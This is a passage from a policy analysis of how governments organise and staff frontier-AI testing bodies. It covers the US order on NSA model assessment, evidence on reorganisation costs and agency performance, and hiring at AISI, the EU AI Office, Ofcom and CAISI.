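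The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with government mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would help catch the NSA's mistakes but would tell the public very little, because the assessors would work under the same secrecy.

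The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which is perhaps the more urgent change. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and officials who help distribute it in private can reward friends. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the arrangement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company was challenging in court.

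### Harms outside the agency's field

The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. This reflects the NSA's expertise and the alarm over Mythos, but a model that was poor at hacking and excellent at designing biological viruses could fall below the threshold. Bearman wants the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the ability to speed up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien would extend the process to models that companies use internally and never plan to release. The case for covering internal models has looked stronger since the Hugging Face attack in July.

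Gottheimer's bill would address the weapons gap, but the NSA would need help because much of the relevant American expertise is in the Energy Department's national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have weapons experts and classified facilities, so a government that favours the security model might do better to give them the biological and nuclear tests and leave the hacking tests to the NSA.

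Everyday harms, such as faulty benefits decisions, would stay with ordinary regulators. Supporters can fairly say that a body set up to prevent catastrophes shouldn't have to handle these harms too, but this division of work only succeeds if the regulators have enough money and staff.

### When the leader changes

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and a successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as quickly. The people at the centre change even faster. NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* notes that Clayton's appointment was the second arrangement for leading AI policy across the administration in less than two years, after Sacks's time in the role. Horizon remarks that few observers at the start of 2026 would have predicted the Treasury's large role in AI security.

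Defenders of a central office can answer that it doesn't need to last. It can start the work while a leader is paying attention and then hand it to a permanent organisation. The Force's charter allows its functions to move to a government agency after the 120 days. But somebody has to prepare that agency in the meantime, and an office that takes over the work without building up its successor may leave little behind.

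One possible successor is a civilian body. Two days after the order, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would write CAISI into law within the Commerce Department and authorise $100 million a year for it until 2029, about ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. OpenAI has also argued for a civilian evaluator, though a company may simply prefer a weaker examiner than the NSA. A civilian body would find it easier to share results with the regulators and hospitals that need them, and it could still borrow the NSA's specialists for tests that require secret information.

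## Do reorganisations and new agencies improve performance?

AISI was reorganised in July 2026, when it moved to the centre of British government, and the Super Intelligence Force's work will be reorganised too if Trump hands it to a permanent agency. There are too few AI bodies, and they are too young, to tell whether such changes help. But auditors and academics have studied reorganisation elsewhere in government for decades, mainly in ministries, tax offices and agencies that deliver services.

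Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that a government was already doing and decided to move. It is therefore a better guide to the decision to move AISI than the decision to found it, because hardly anyone in the British state was testing frontier models before 2023.

### What reorganising costs

The fullest British count of government reorganisations is *Reorganising central government* (2010), a study of their costs and results by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The office identified 93 reorganisations between May 2005 and June 2009, ranging from transfers of a single unit to the creation of whole departments. It surveyed the 51 most significant and estimated that they cost £780 million in total, or about £15 million each. Staff costs made up 41% of that, largely because of redundancy payments and pay rises for people who now worked beside better-paid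 colleagues.

The bodies reported only £550 million of the total. The auditors estimated the rest from similar reorganisations, because many respondents listed activities without giving their cost. They still thought the total was too low, since it left out the 42 smaller changes, much of what parent departments spent, and the work that didn't get done while people settled in. It also doesn't subtract any savings.

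The benefits were even harder to find. None of the departments surveyed had set a measure for what its reorganisation was meant to achieve, and one finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were". About three-quarters of arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, had set measures. The National Audit Office concluded that nobody could demonstrate value for money, which does not mean that the reorganisations had failed.

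Some reorganisations probably worked. Ministers put the Office of the Third Sector, which dealt with charities, in the Cabinet Office and gave it its own minister. More than three-quarters of the outside partners and officials the auditors asked thought it had been at least fairly successful in raising the sector's influence across government. The respondents had an interest in charities, so they may have been generous, but their answers are some evidence that a small team gains influence by sitting at the centre of government.

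Ministers also tend to underestimate the cost of reorganisation. When the coalition government set out to abolish 262 public bodies, the National Audit Office warned that the transition could cost up to £830 million, almost double the Cabinet Office's original estimate (Johnstone, 2012, *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO*).

The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million directly and up to £34 million more in lost productivity. The similarity to the auditors' £15 million is partly coincidence, because their figure is an average over 51 very different changes. The table gives estimates for particular departments, as reported by the Institute, The Independent and two Civil Service World articles, *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs* and *What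 does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* (2026).

| New or merged department | Estimated cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Climate Change | £15m in the first year | Civil Service World |
| Innovation, Universities and Skills | Just over £15m | The Independent |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | At least £24.7m | Civil Service World |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | More than £30m | Civil Service World |
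| Work and Pensions | About £170m | Institute for Government |

Work and Pensions cost so much mainly because its staff got a more generous pay settlement. Innovation, Universities and Skills lasted only two years. At the Foreign Office, turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled after the merger, which would matter more to a testing body than the £24.7 million.

Haste explains some of these problems. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, a 2010 Institute for Government and London School of Economics study by White and Dunleavy, drew on interviews with senior civil servants who had been through mergers and demergers over 30 years. It concluded that the changes were usually poorly managed and always costly. Half of the major changes between 1979 and 2009 came with less than four days to prepare. One weakness of such interviews is that an official who spent a year matching pay scales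 may remember the disruption better than a benefit that arrived after they had moved on.

The standard American example is the Department of Homeland Security, which merged 22 agencies in 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the merger on its list of high-risk federal programmes that January, before the department opened. The GAO narrowed the entry to the department's management in 2013, but IT and financial management were still on the list in 2025. This is the longest audit record of any recent merger, and it shows how slowly merged agencies combine their computer systems and accounts. The audits can't establish whether the merger made the country safer, because there was no comparison case in which the agencies stayed separate.

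The National Audit Office proposed a cheaper way to reorganise. For the first two years, most staff would stay where they were, while reporting lines changed and a small team supported the minister. The government would wait until then to decide whether a permanent restructuring was worth it.

The auditors found that transferring oversight of a body from one department to another was the simplest change, while mergers of several organisations typically cost over £25 million. AISI's move in 2026 looks like a cheap change if its staff keep their offices, contracts and computers, but the break-up of DSIT is closer to the expensive mergers.

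### Do separate agencies perform better?

From the 1980s, many governments moved public tasks out of ministries and into separate bodies with some managerial freedom, a process called agencification. The theory was that a manager with one job, control over staff and a clear target would do better than a ministry with many jobs. Supporters of a standalone AI regulator make a similar argument about focus.

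Overman and van Thiel (2016), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, compared 20 countries and found that agencification went with lower public sector output and efficiency. They measured value for money by dividing a government performance score by the share of national income the government spent (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019, *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*). A country with a large welfare state will do badly on that measure even if its hospitals are excellent.

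The direction of causation is also unclear. *The proliferation of autonomous agencies* (Meijer, 2016), a master's student's review of Overman's doctoral dissertation on the same question, notes that the cross-country data cover a single point in time. Several of the countries were post-communist states that may have created agencies because their ministries already worked badly. Meijer also notes that agencies were associated with better performance in seven of the eight sectors where they appeared before 1980. Perhaps governments began with the tasks that were easiest to separate.

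Overman's evidence on staff is stronger, because he followed people over time and compared agency staff with ministry staff in three organisations. Staff became less satisfied after their organisation became an agency, mainly because of their career prospects and the agency's preoccupation with results. Three organisations are a weak basis for generalising, but the finding is relevant to a testing body that depends on people who could earn more elsewhere.

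Christopher Pollitt and Sorin Dan reviewed more than 500 studies of management reform in Europe. According to Cingolani and Fazekas's summary, only about a fifth of the studies rested on empirical work, and most of those that measured anything looked at internal processes rather than results for the public. The studies mostly reported improvements in processes and more attention to users, but about half also warned of side effects such as fragmentation and poor coordination. Few of the studies had a credible comparison group, which limits what the review can conclude.

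Hammerschmid, Van de Walle and colleagues used a survey of 7,247 senior officials in 20 European countries and found no relation between creating agencies and how the officials thought performance had changed. More flexible employment was associated with better perceived performance. These are opinions, and officials who introduced a reform may rate it too favourably, but the contrast is relevant because an AI unit can get flexible hiring without becoming a separate agency.

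Cingolani and Fazekas judged performance by prices rather than opinions. They matched about 14,000 contracts that 99 agencies in Germany, Spain and Britain had awarded between 2006 and 2016 with similar contracts from the rest of central government. For instance, they would compare a health agency's purchase of medicines with a health ministry's. They then measured how far the winning bid fell below the reference price set before the tender.

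Agencies got an average discount of 9.4%, against 6.6% for comparable central government buyers. Most of the gain came from agencies at least six years old, whose discounts were 5.2 percentage points larger, compared with 2 points for younger agencies. The paper concludes that professional skill takes time to build.

That is plausible, but survivorship bias could explain part of it. Spain closed many of its new agencies or folded them back into ministries, so the old agencies in the data are the ones that survived. Most of the effect also came from Spain. In Britain the extra discount was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and agencies took about 48 days longer to decide on a contract. The study leaves out set-up costs, and buying cheaply is only a small part of most agencies' purpose.

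Other studies have mixed results, and can be cited to argue either that agencies work or that they don't. Aidan Vining and colleagues followed 13 agencies in Québec for ten years and found that they became more efficient, but by less each year until the gain levelled off. Kim and Cho studied 44 Korean agencies and found that those with more freedom over personnel and money performed worse, while those whose results were assessed performed better.

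### Why bad years make new agencies look good

Governments often create agencies when something has gone wrong, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. Suppose a country normally collects taxes worth 15% of its national income. A crisis cuts this to 13%, the government sets up a new tax agency, and two years later revenue is back at 15%. If we only compared revenue before and after the reform, we would credit the agency with the whole two-point rise, although revenue might have recovered under the old department. This is called selection bias, because whatever led the government to choose the reform also affects the result.

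Sub-Saharan Africa offers the best test of whether new agencies improve performance. Since the 1990s many of its governments have moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a semi-autonomous revenue authority, often under pressure from donors. *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom 2018) covers 46 countries from 1980 to 2015, of which 21 had set up an authority. The outcome, tax revenue as a share of national income, is unusually easy to measure for public administration.

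Dom found just the sort of dip that causes the problem. On average, revenue fell about four years before an authority opened and then recovered. Allowing only for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year, the authorities seemed to raise revenue by about 9%. Dom then added one more piece of information, the previous year's revenue:

*revenue this year = effect of the authority + γ × revenue last year + country effect + year effect + unexplained remainder*

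Dom estimated γ, the share of last year's revenue level that carries over to this year, at 0.78. When Dom accounted for past revenue, the apparent effect of an authority fell from 9% to 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The 1.1% effect in the new estimate would build up to about 5% over time if it lasted (1.1 divided by 0.22), because revenue carries over from one period to the next. The margin of error would grow with it, so Dom's result is compatible with a useful gain or a loss. Dom is rightly cautious in concluding that the authorities "do not demonstrably increase (or decrease) revenue collected".

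Dom also looked for countries that had adopted the reform for reasons unconnected with their revenue. Britain had promoted these authorities and France preferred centralised ministries, so a country that got more of its aid from Britain was more likely to have one. Using only that variation, Dom again found no clear effect, but the estimate is very imprecise. At the usual level of confidence, it is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third, so it adds little to the main result.

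A later study of the region, *What we hoped for and what we achieved*, agrees about total revenue but finds that the authorities increased revenue from direct taxes, such as income tax. Dom found the same in one model but not in another. An authority may therefore help with taxes that depend on skilled examination of a firm's accounts. That would be encouraging for technical regulators, but the evidence is thin.

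There are other reasons not to conclude that independence is useless. Dom uses a legal definition, and some authorities that are independent on paper may take orders from the minister in practice. Good and bad authorities could also cancel each other out in the average. And Dom compares them with conventional tax departments, whether or not those were also reforming, so this isn't a direct test of whether a new agency does better than an old department with the same extra money.

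Selection bias can also arise when new agencies are created where support is unusually strong. The African countries that adopted revenue authorities collected more tax than the others even before the first authorities opened, so a simple comparison would overstate the reform's effect. Similarly, AISI began with a keen prime minister and generous funding, so comparing it with a poorer body cannot separate the effect of its organisation from the effect of that support. CAISI, with its far smaller budget, is even weaker evidence on the merits of a standards agency as a host.

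The timing problem affects AI bodies too. The June 2026 executive order followed the alarm over Mythos, and a new body that opens after a scare will get some of the credit if the following year is calmer. The bias could also make a new body look worse than it is, since AI capabilities are rising quickly and incidents may increase however good the body is. Comparing the number of incidents before and after a reorganisation would therefore be almost useless for judging its effect.

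### A specialist unit inside an existing body

A recent evaluation from Georgia comes closer to a choice governments face over AI. Georgia abolished its special tax office for large firms in 2010, partly because of political interference and misuse of audits. In September 2021 it created a new one inside its revenue service for 203 firms, which paid about a quarter of all government revenue. In *Who Pays When Tax Administration Improves?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Atsebi, Chikviladze and colleagues (2026) compared these firms with others from 2017 to 2024.

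The office raised tax assessments by an estimated 0.4 to 0.7% of national income a year, with no change in tax rates. It did fewer audits but chose them better, and gave firms more help in complying. The gains were largest where transactions left a good paper trail.

The timing makes this study more credible than most of its kind. Georgia had agreed to create the office in 2017, but training and then the pandemic delayed it, and it opened when revenue was strong, so the dip that Dom found in Africa is less likely to explain the gain. But the government chose the firms by size, and large firms may have recovered from the pandemic differently from small ones. The study weights the comparison to try to correct for this. Two of its five authors work for the revenue service, so an independent repeat would be welcome. The study also found signs that compliance fell modestly among smaller firms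 as attention moved to the large ones.

Georgia's unit resembles the proposals to strengthen existing regulators more than it resembles AISI. It had the revenue service's legal powers from its first day and could concentrate on a small number of very important firms, much as a regulator of frontier AI developers could. But special offices of this kind usually have about three times as many officers per firm as an ordinary tax office, so the unit's results could be due to specialisation or simply to having more staff.

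### When reform works

If organisational form explains so little on average, something else must explain why some reforms succeed. *Public Sector Reform* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined this question for Bank-supported reforms between 1999 and 2006. It relied heavily on the Bank's own ratings of how well countries ran their public sectors, supplemented by country case studies. Most borrowers improved in at least some respect. Financial management and tax administration usually got better, but the civil service usually didn't.

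New anti-corruption laws and commissions did especially badly, because they often lacked support from political leaders and the courts. This is uncomfortable for supporters of a new AI regulator, which would also be a new body that has to investigate powerful people. The evidence has its own selection problem, because governments that borrow for a reform differ from those that don't. The Bank was also, in effect, rating its own lending. Comparing tax reforms with civil service reforms is still useful, because both had the same lender and the same rating system.

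Matt Andrews, a development scholar at Harvard, argues that many of the failures occur because governments under pressure copy the outward form of successful institutions. This can win approval from donors long before anything works. Andrews and his co-authors call this copying "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that have evolved to look like dangerous ones. In a 2010 study of financial management in 31 African countries, he found that governments were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and that practice lagged behind new laws and procedures.

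He also found that reforms went further when they involved only a few people. A few finance ministry officials can change how a budget is written, but thousands of officials elsewhere must then change how they spend it. The study relied on standard assessments, which are better at recording whether a procedure exists than whether anyone follows it, so it would, if anything, understate the gap between form and practice.

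The same thing could easily happen with AI. A country can announce an institute, appoint a director and join the international network without employing anyone who can break a model's safeguards. The institute may look much like AISI from abroad. An outsider could check by asking which models it has tested before release and what developers changed as a result.

Researchers use the term "pockets of effectiveness" for organisations in a mostly ineffective state that perform their official tasks relatively well and keep doing so for years. Central banks and finance ministries are common examples. The concept is relevant here because a small specialist unit also hopes to perform well even if the government around it does not.

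Sam Hickey and colleagues compared such organisations in *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-building and Development in Africa* (2023). They used interviews and traced the rise and decline of finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. How well these organisations performed depended heavily on whether political leaders needed them to work. A president who needs revenue or lenders' confidence has a reason to protect good officials from interference. The organisations also needed heads with technical ability and political skill, who could keep the president's trust while building a professional culture.

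Legal independence alone did not produce these conditions. Some of the organisations had similar statutes throughout their good and bad periods, so changes in the statute can't explain the difference. But Hickey's team studied few cases and identified them partly by reputation. Knowing that an organisation succeeded also makes it easy to conclude that its leader was skilful. The approach is more convincing for tracing one organisation over time than for ranking different ones.

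Erin McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) argues that able and committed people work best when there are enough of them in one place to set their own habits, and that the same people scattered through a weak organisation would gradually adopt its habits. She studied effective groups within the Ghanaian state, some of them smaller than a department. Her evidence comes mostly from close observation of groups that succeeded, so it is hard to know how many similar groups failed. Still, her argument gives a reason to doubt plans that would divide a country's few AI testers among a dozen regulators.

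### What carries over to a few hundred testers

The British and American cost figures mostly don't apply to a small AI body, because they describe departments with thousands of staff, several computer systems and buildings to give up. Civil Service World reports the think tank's rule that a fifth of the staff lose about 20% of their productivity for ten months or more. In a unit of 200 people, that would be 40 people losing a fifth of their output, or about seven person-years of work over ten months, which even a small government can afford.

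A reorganisation could seriously weaken a testing body if it loses the few people who know how to do the hardest tests. The National Audit Office listed lost expertise and institutional memory among the costs it couldn't measure, and these losses matter more where three specialists may hold most of the knowledge of a method. If a reorganised unit takes ten months to return to full speed, models could by then handle cyber tasks four times as long as those they could handle at the start, at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026.

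The failure to set measures for past reorganisations is just as relevant to AI testing bodies. Before moving one, a government could record how many models the body tests before release, how long it takes to report, how many specialists leave each year, and how often a developer or regulator acts on a finding. It could then check the same figures two years later. Without them, ministers could call almost any reorganisation a success, though the figures would not prove that the move had caused any change.

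Average results from studies of agencies are a poor guide to how an AI testing body would perform. A revenue authority does similar work millions of times and its results can be measured every year, while a testing body may make a few dozen important judgements whose value depends on accidents that didn't happen. Evidence that an agency buys goods more cheaply doesn't show whether a team can find a dangerous capability. The studies are also of little use in assessing a regulator for frontier models, because they compare two ways of doing the same job, and nobody in Britain currently regulates those models.

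But they weaken a common argument for making such a regulator a separate agency. Focus and managerial freedom may well be useful, but research on other agencies doesn't show that they reliably improve results, so supporters have to base their case on the regulator's powers. Parliament could give those powers to a new agency or to an existing body, as Georgia did with its tax unit.

If agencies take about six years to show their advantages, as the finding about age suggests, AISI is only halfway there, and a new British regulator created in 2027 would reach that age in 2033. On this evidence, supporters of a new agency can't promise results for 2028, and 2029 would be too early to call it a failure. Frontier AI may develop too quickly for a wait that long, which makes the case for using organisations that already work stronger than it would be in a slower field.

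## How long it takes to hire the staff

Most existing regulators would have to recruit testers just as a new body would, because few employ anyone who can break a frontier model's safeguards. They already have offices, a payroll and legal powers, but how fast they could hire testers depends mainly on civil service rules, which governments can change without creating a new institution.

### Permission, checks and conflicts of interest

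A manager first needs permission to fill a post. In Britain the number of people joining the civil service fell by more than 30% in the year to March 2025, probably because of recruitment freezes, according to the Institute for Government. The American limits were tighter. The Trump administration wanted one hire for every four departures in 2025, and FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing* reports even fewer, with about 68,000 hires against 317,000 departures.

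Since October 2025, a committee at each US agency has also had to approve every vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) requires agency leaders to write hiring plans aimed at the areas of greatest need and revise them every quarter. An AI unit could do well if the head of its agency thinks its work is urgent.

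The agency then has to define the job. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency needs a new job analysis for a post unlike its others, but can reuse an old one for similar posts. So an agency's first AI tester will take longer to hire than later ones.

The usual American selection method is also a poor way to find testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) says 90% of openly competed job announcements relied solely on applicants' self-assessments and a personnel officer's reading of their résumés. Neither would reveal whether someone can bypass a model's safeguards. The administration's *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) tells agencies to use technical assessments instead. The same reform added four essay questions to most vacancy announcements, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's executive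 orders, which may put off some good engineers.

Standard British security clearance normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, which is a problem for a unit that recruits from American universities and laboratories. A civilian unit can give new staff unclassified work while they wait for clearance, but a security agency usually can't, so hiring is likely to be slower if a government puts its testers in one.

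Conflict-of-interest rules affect the most experienced candidates. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their financial interests. A researcher who still owns shares in an AI company may have to sell them, get a waiver or avoid working on that company's models. Britain relies more on staff declaring their interests and on managers keeping them off particular work. A ban on hiring former AI company staff would be simpler, but it would have excluded some of the most senior people at the AI Security Institute, which lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its leaders.

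Secondments avoid some of these delays, because the person keeps a job to return to and the government doesn't have to match a whole career's pay. Civil Service World's *Purpose, platforms and people* describes a programme of this kind in the British civil service. The US Tech Force is similar but larger, and aims to have about 1,000 engineers serve two years each. The administration announced it late in 2025 and the first recruit started in May 2026, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026), so it took roughly five months even with the president's support.

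Short terms mean that the government must keep hiring to replace people who leave. If everyone in a Tech Force of 1,000 left after two years, it would need about 42 recruits a month to maintain that size. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work* reports doubts about the programme's lasting effect and the qualifications of its younger applicants. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, who also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, responds that young people think about work in short stages and that anyone who wants to stay can.

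### Official hiring times

The US figures come from OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* and, for 2023, FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The British figures come from the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) and a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2024). None of these figures is specific to AI specialists.

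| Country and measure | Days | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US, average | 101.2 | Financial year 2023 |
| US, average | 101 | Financial year 2024 |
| US, target | 80 | Financial years 2026 and 2027 |
| UK, average across departments, counted from the job advert | 100 | Published 2023 |
| UK, range of departmental medians, grades below the senior civil service | 25 to 69 | April to June 2024 |
| UK, range of departmental medians, first two senior pay bands | 20 to 70 | April to June 2024 |

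The figures don't establish that hiring in Britain has become much faster, though it seems to have. A few very slow campaigns raise an average but barely affect a median, and the two sources may not measure to the same end point. The civil service has only recently introduced common recruitment measures across departments. American figures have similar problems. In *The watchdog gets watched*, Newhouse (2026) reports that even the Government Accountability Office had left some data out of its own hiring times and had been inconsistent about when the process began.

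The Federation of American Scientists divides the American average into 55 days to an accepted offer and another 46 before the person starts. The second period is risky for an AI unit because a candidate who has accepted may get better offers while waiting to start.

The number of people who join an agency each month depends much more on how many posts it may fill and whether good candidates will accept the pay than on how long each hire takes. An agency that runs many hiring campaigns at once can take 100 days over each and still have ten people start every month. Cutting the wait from 101 days to 80 brings each person in three weeks earlier, but it raises the monthly number only if fewer candidates give up.

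### Public pay and company pay

In 2025 AISI advertised most of its technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a special allowance. The jobs were outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff. Anthropic advertised research jobs in London that year from around £250,000, excluding shares. In the US, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while comparable Anthropic jobs in San Francisco started at about $315,000.

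AISI's best-paid researchers could have earned at least £100,000 more elsewhere in London. Annual pay rises won't close the gap, since the latest senior award of 3.25% would add less than £5,000 to a £145,000 salary. In its *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025), the UK government still expected the award, which included a further 0.5% for correcting anomalies, to help recruitment.

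Government can pay more when it chooses to. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence, a long-established department, advertised for a chief AI officer at up to £185,000, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. It is harder to get such a salary approved for forty researchers than for one senior post, partly because the researchers would then earn more than their managers.

Money is not AISI's main difficulty. If it paid 100 technical staff the top of its 2025 range, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its £66 million annual budget. Pensions and employer taxes would add several million more, but that would still leave plenty for computing. CAISI's budget would limit its staff numbers however quickly it could hire. If each employee costs $200,000, its $10 million a year would pay for 50 people and nothing else.

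### An invented example

The effect of hiring freedom is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a body hires *h* people a month and a fixed share *a* of its staff leaves each month. After *t* months of hiring it has

*staff = h(1 − (1 − a)^t) / a*

Suppose each body loses 2% of its staff a month (*a* = 2%), or about a fifth each year. A new unit spends four months setting itself up and then hires six people a month. An existing regulator starts hiring immediately, but its pay and approval rules limit it to two hires a month. Both start with no AI staff. The table shows each body's staff at month 24, and what each would have had under the other's hiring rules.

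| Invented example: staff at month 24 | Two hires a month | Six hires a month |
|---|---|---|
| New unit, after four months of setting up | 33 | 100 |
| Existing regulator, starting at once | 38 | 115 |

The new unit has more staff than the slower regulator by month six and ends with 100 people, compared with the regulator's 38. But a regulator with the same freedom to hire as the new unit would end with 115. Starting four months earlier adds between 5 and 15 people, while hiring six people a month instead of two adds about 70.

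A body stops growing when it loses as many people each month as it hires. This happens at a headcount of *h/a*, which is 300 for the faster body and 100 for the slower one. If 4% of the new unit's staff left each month instead of 2%, it would have 84 people at month 24 and could never pass 150.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats all recruits as equal, when two excellent hires a month would be worth more to a testing body than six mediocre ones. It also assumes that the supply of candidates never runs out. If each of the 13 or more British regulators with AI responsibilities wanted ten specialists, they would need at least 130 in total and would mostly be bidding against each other. That is more people than AISI had in late 2025, if its "100+" was close to the true number.

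### AISI since 2023

In 2023, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still the Frontier AI Taskforce, the science department told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament. An older, undated AISI description lists more than 30 technical staff, and one from late 2025 or after lists more than 100. The New York Times report carried by The Indian Express put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the later AISI figure because AISI also has policy and operations teams. The newspaper may have used the technical figure for everyone.

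If AISI grew from 14 to 100 technical staff in about 28 months while losing 2% of them a month, it must have hired a little over four a month. That is quick by government standards, though slower than the new unit in the example.

AISI's hiring methods also look more like a technology company's than a ministry's. It takes applications through Greenhouse, recruitment software used by many technology companies. Its advert for research engineers and scientists, *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered applicants "direct lines to No. 10", which few regulators could promise.

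The leadership of the AI Security Institute (AISI) has been less stable than its headcount suggests. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that AISI's founding director left for a promotion in its parent department in 2025, around the time its technology chief began splitting her time between AISI and Downing Street. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest, including one for a research director. That is a short list for an institute about to receive another £120 million, so it will probably take a while to use the money to hire testers.

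### The EU AI Office against its plan

In December 2023 the EU promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act, according to the European Business Review, which complained that the AI Office then spread its staff across other tasks such as international coordination. The Office still had no leader in the spring of 2024, and Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* described concerns about slow hiring and a small budget. On 29 May the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

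It missed that date by a long way. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later counted just over 125 staff and attributed the shortfall to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states. In 2026 the Commission confirmed that the Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit therefore has fewer than half as many technical staff as AISI, although the Office has legal duties towards every general-purpose model on the European market.

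The total number of staff is a poor measure of progress in hiring. The Commission built the Office around an existing directorate, so many of its staff were not new recruits, and some work on research and innovation. The Centre for Future Generations, which surveyed the world's AI institutes in 2024, had warned about relying on existing staff. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, it called talent the main bottleneck and doubted that the EU institutions already employed a highly qualified AI scientist.

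Recruitment still lags behind the law. In July, the European Commission (2026) published a call for staff in the compliance and safety units of the EU's AI Office. The call stayed open until 8 September, five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. It offered one-year contracts, renewable up to six years in total. A specialist with a permanent job would have to give it up for one guaranteed year, and the Office will lose contract staff after six years even if they want to stay. The Office also plans to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

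### Ofcom, an existing regulator

Ofcom expanded before it had its new powers under the Online Safety Act. By the end of 2023, just after the Act became law, it had about 350 people working on online safety. Most were not engineers, and some came from Meta, Microsoft and Google.

Ofcom told Parliament in February 2026 that it had about 60 AI and machine learning experts, more people than the EU AI Office has in its entire safety unit. Ofcom took years to build that team, and its specialists mostly work on how online services behave, not on whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. It also had advantages that most British regulators lack. Its employees are not civil servants, so it has more control over their pay, and it has fee income to pay them with.

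### Do new units hire faster because they are new?

Being new was not enough to make Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence grow quickly. The government launched the unit, which builds AI tools for the public sector, with 30 staff in November 2023, the same month that AISI got its first permanent name. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reported that it had 43 of a planned 70 staff by September 2024. Assuming the same 2% left each month, it hired about two people a month, the same rate as the slow regulator in the example. The comparison with AISI is imperfect, because ministers only announced the larger target in 2024 and a general election followed in July. Still, the two units were equally new and belonged to the same department by September.

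The EU AI Office was new as well, and it hired slowly under the Commission's ordinary contracts and procedures. Ofcom was two decades old and built a substantial team with its own pay arrangements and income. AISI was new but had special pay, generous funding and the prime minister's attention. Across these four cases, hiring speed follows funding and exemptions from ordinary pay and hiring rules more closely than the age of the body.

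Four cases are too few to settle the question, and a government can probably grant the exemptions more easily to a new body. When everyone in a unit is a specialist on special pay, there are few colleagues to demand the same. A regulator that paid forty AI testers twice as much as its experienced inspectors would soon get complaints from the inspectors. Specialists also like working with other specialists on unreleased models, and AISI could offer both early on. A regulator could too if it kept its testers in one team and had a legal right of access to the models, though it would need to stop its other departments from giving that team unrelated computing work.

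Some existing bodies may already have more freedom in hiring than they use, and telling their hiring managers about it would cost almost nothing. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of federal hiring managers in 2024 didn't know about the special hiring routes available to them, and 25% didn't know about the incentives they could offer.

Britain could test the rest fairly cheaply by giving one existing regulator AISI's pay range and recruitment rules, and the money to use them. In the invented example, a regulator hiring six people a month has 65 after a year and one hiring two a month has 22, so ministers would know the result well before Parliament could approve a new agency.

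## Which to build first: the staff, the law or the powers

A government can build a technical team in a year or two, but a law giving that team powers often takes longer. A government that wants both has to decide which to start first and what its new staff can usefully do before the law passes.

### Three orders

Britain hired AISI's experts first and left the law for later. This order lets ministers legislate with some knowledge of what they are regulating, an advantage the EU lacked when it drafted the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The risk is that the law may never come, because a unit that gets most of what it needs through voluntary cooperation makes legislation look less urgent, and ministers always have other bills to pass. At the end of November 2026, AISI still lacked the statutory footing that ministers had planned to give it.

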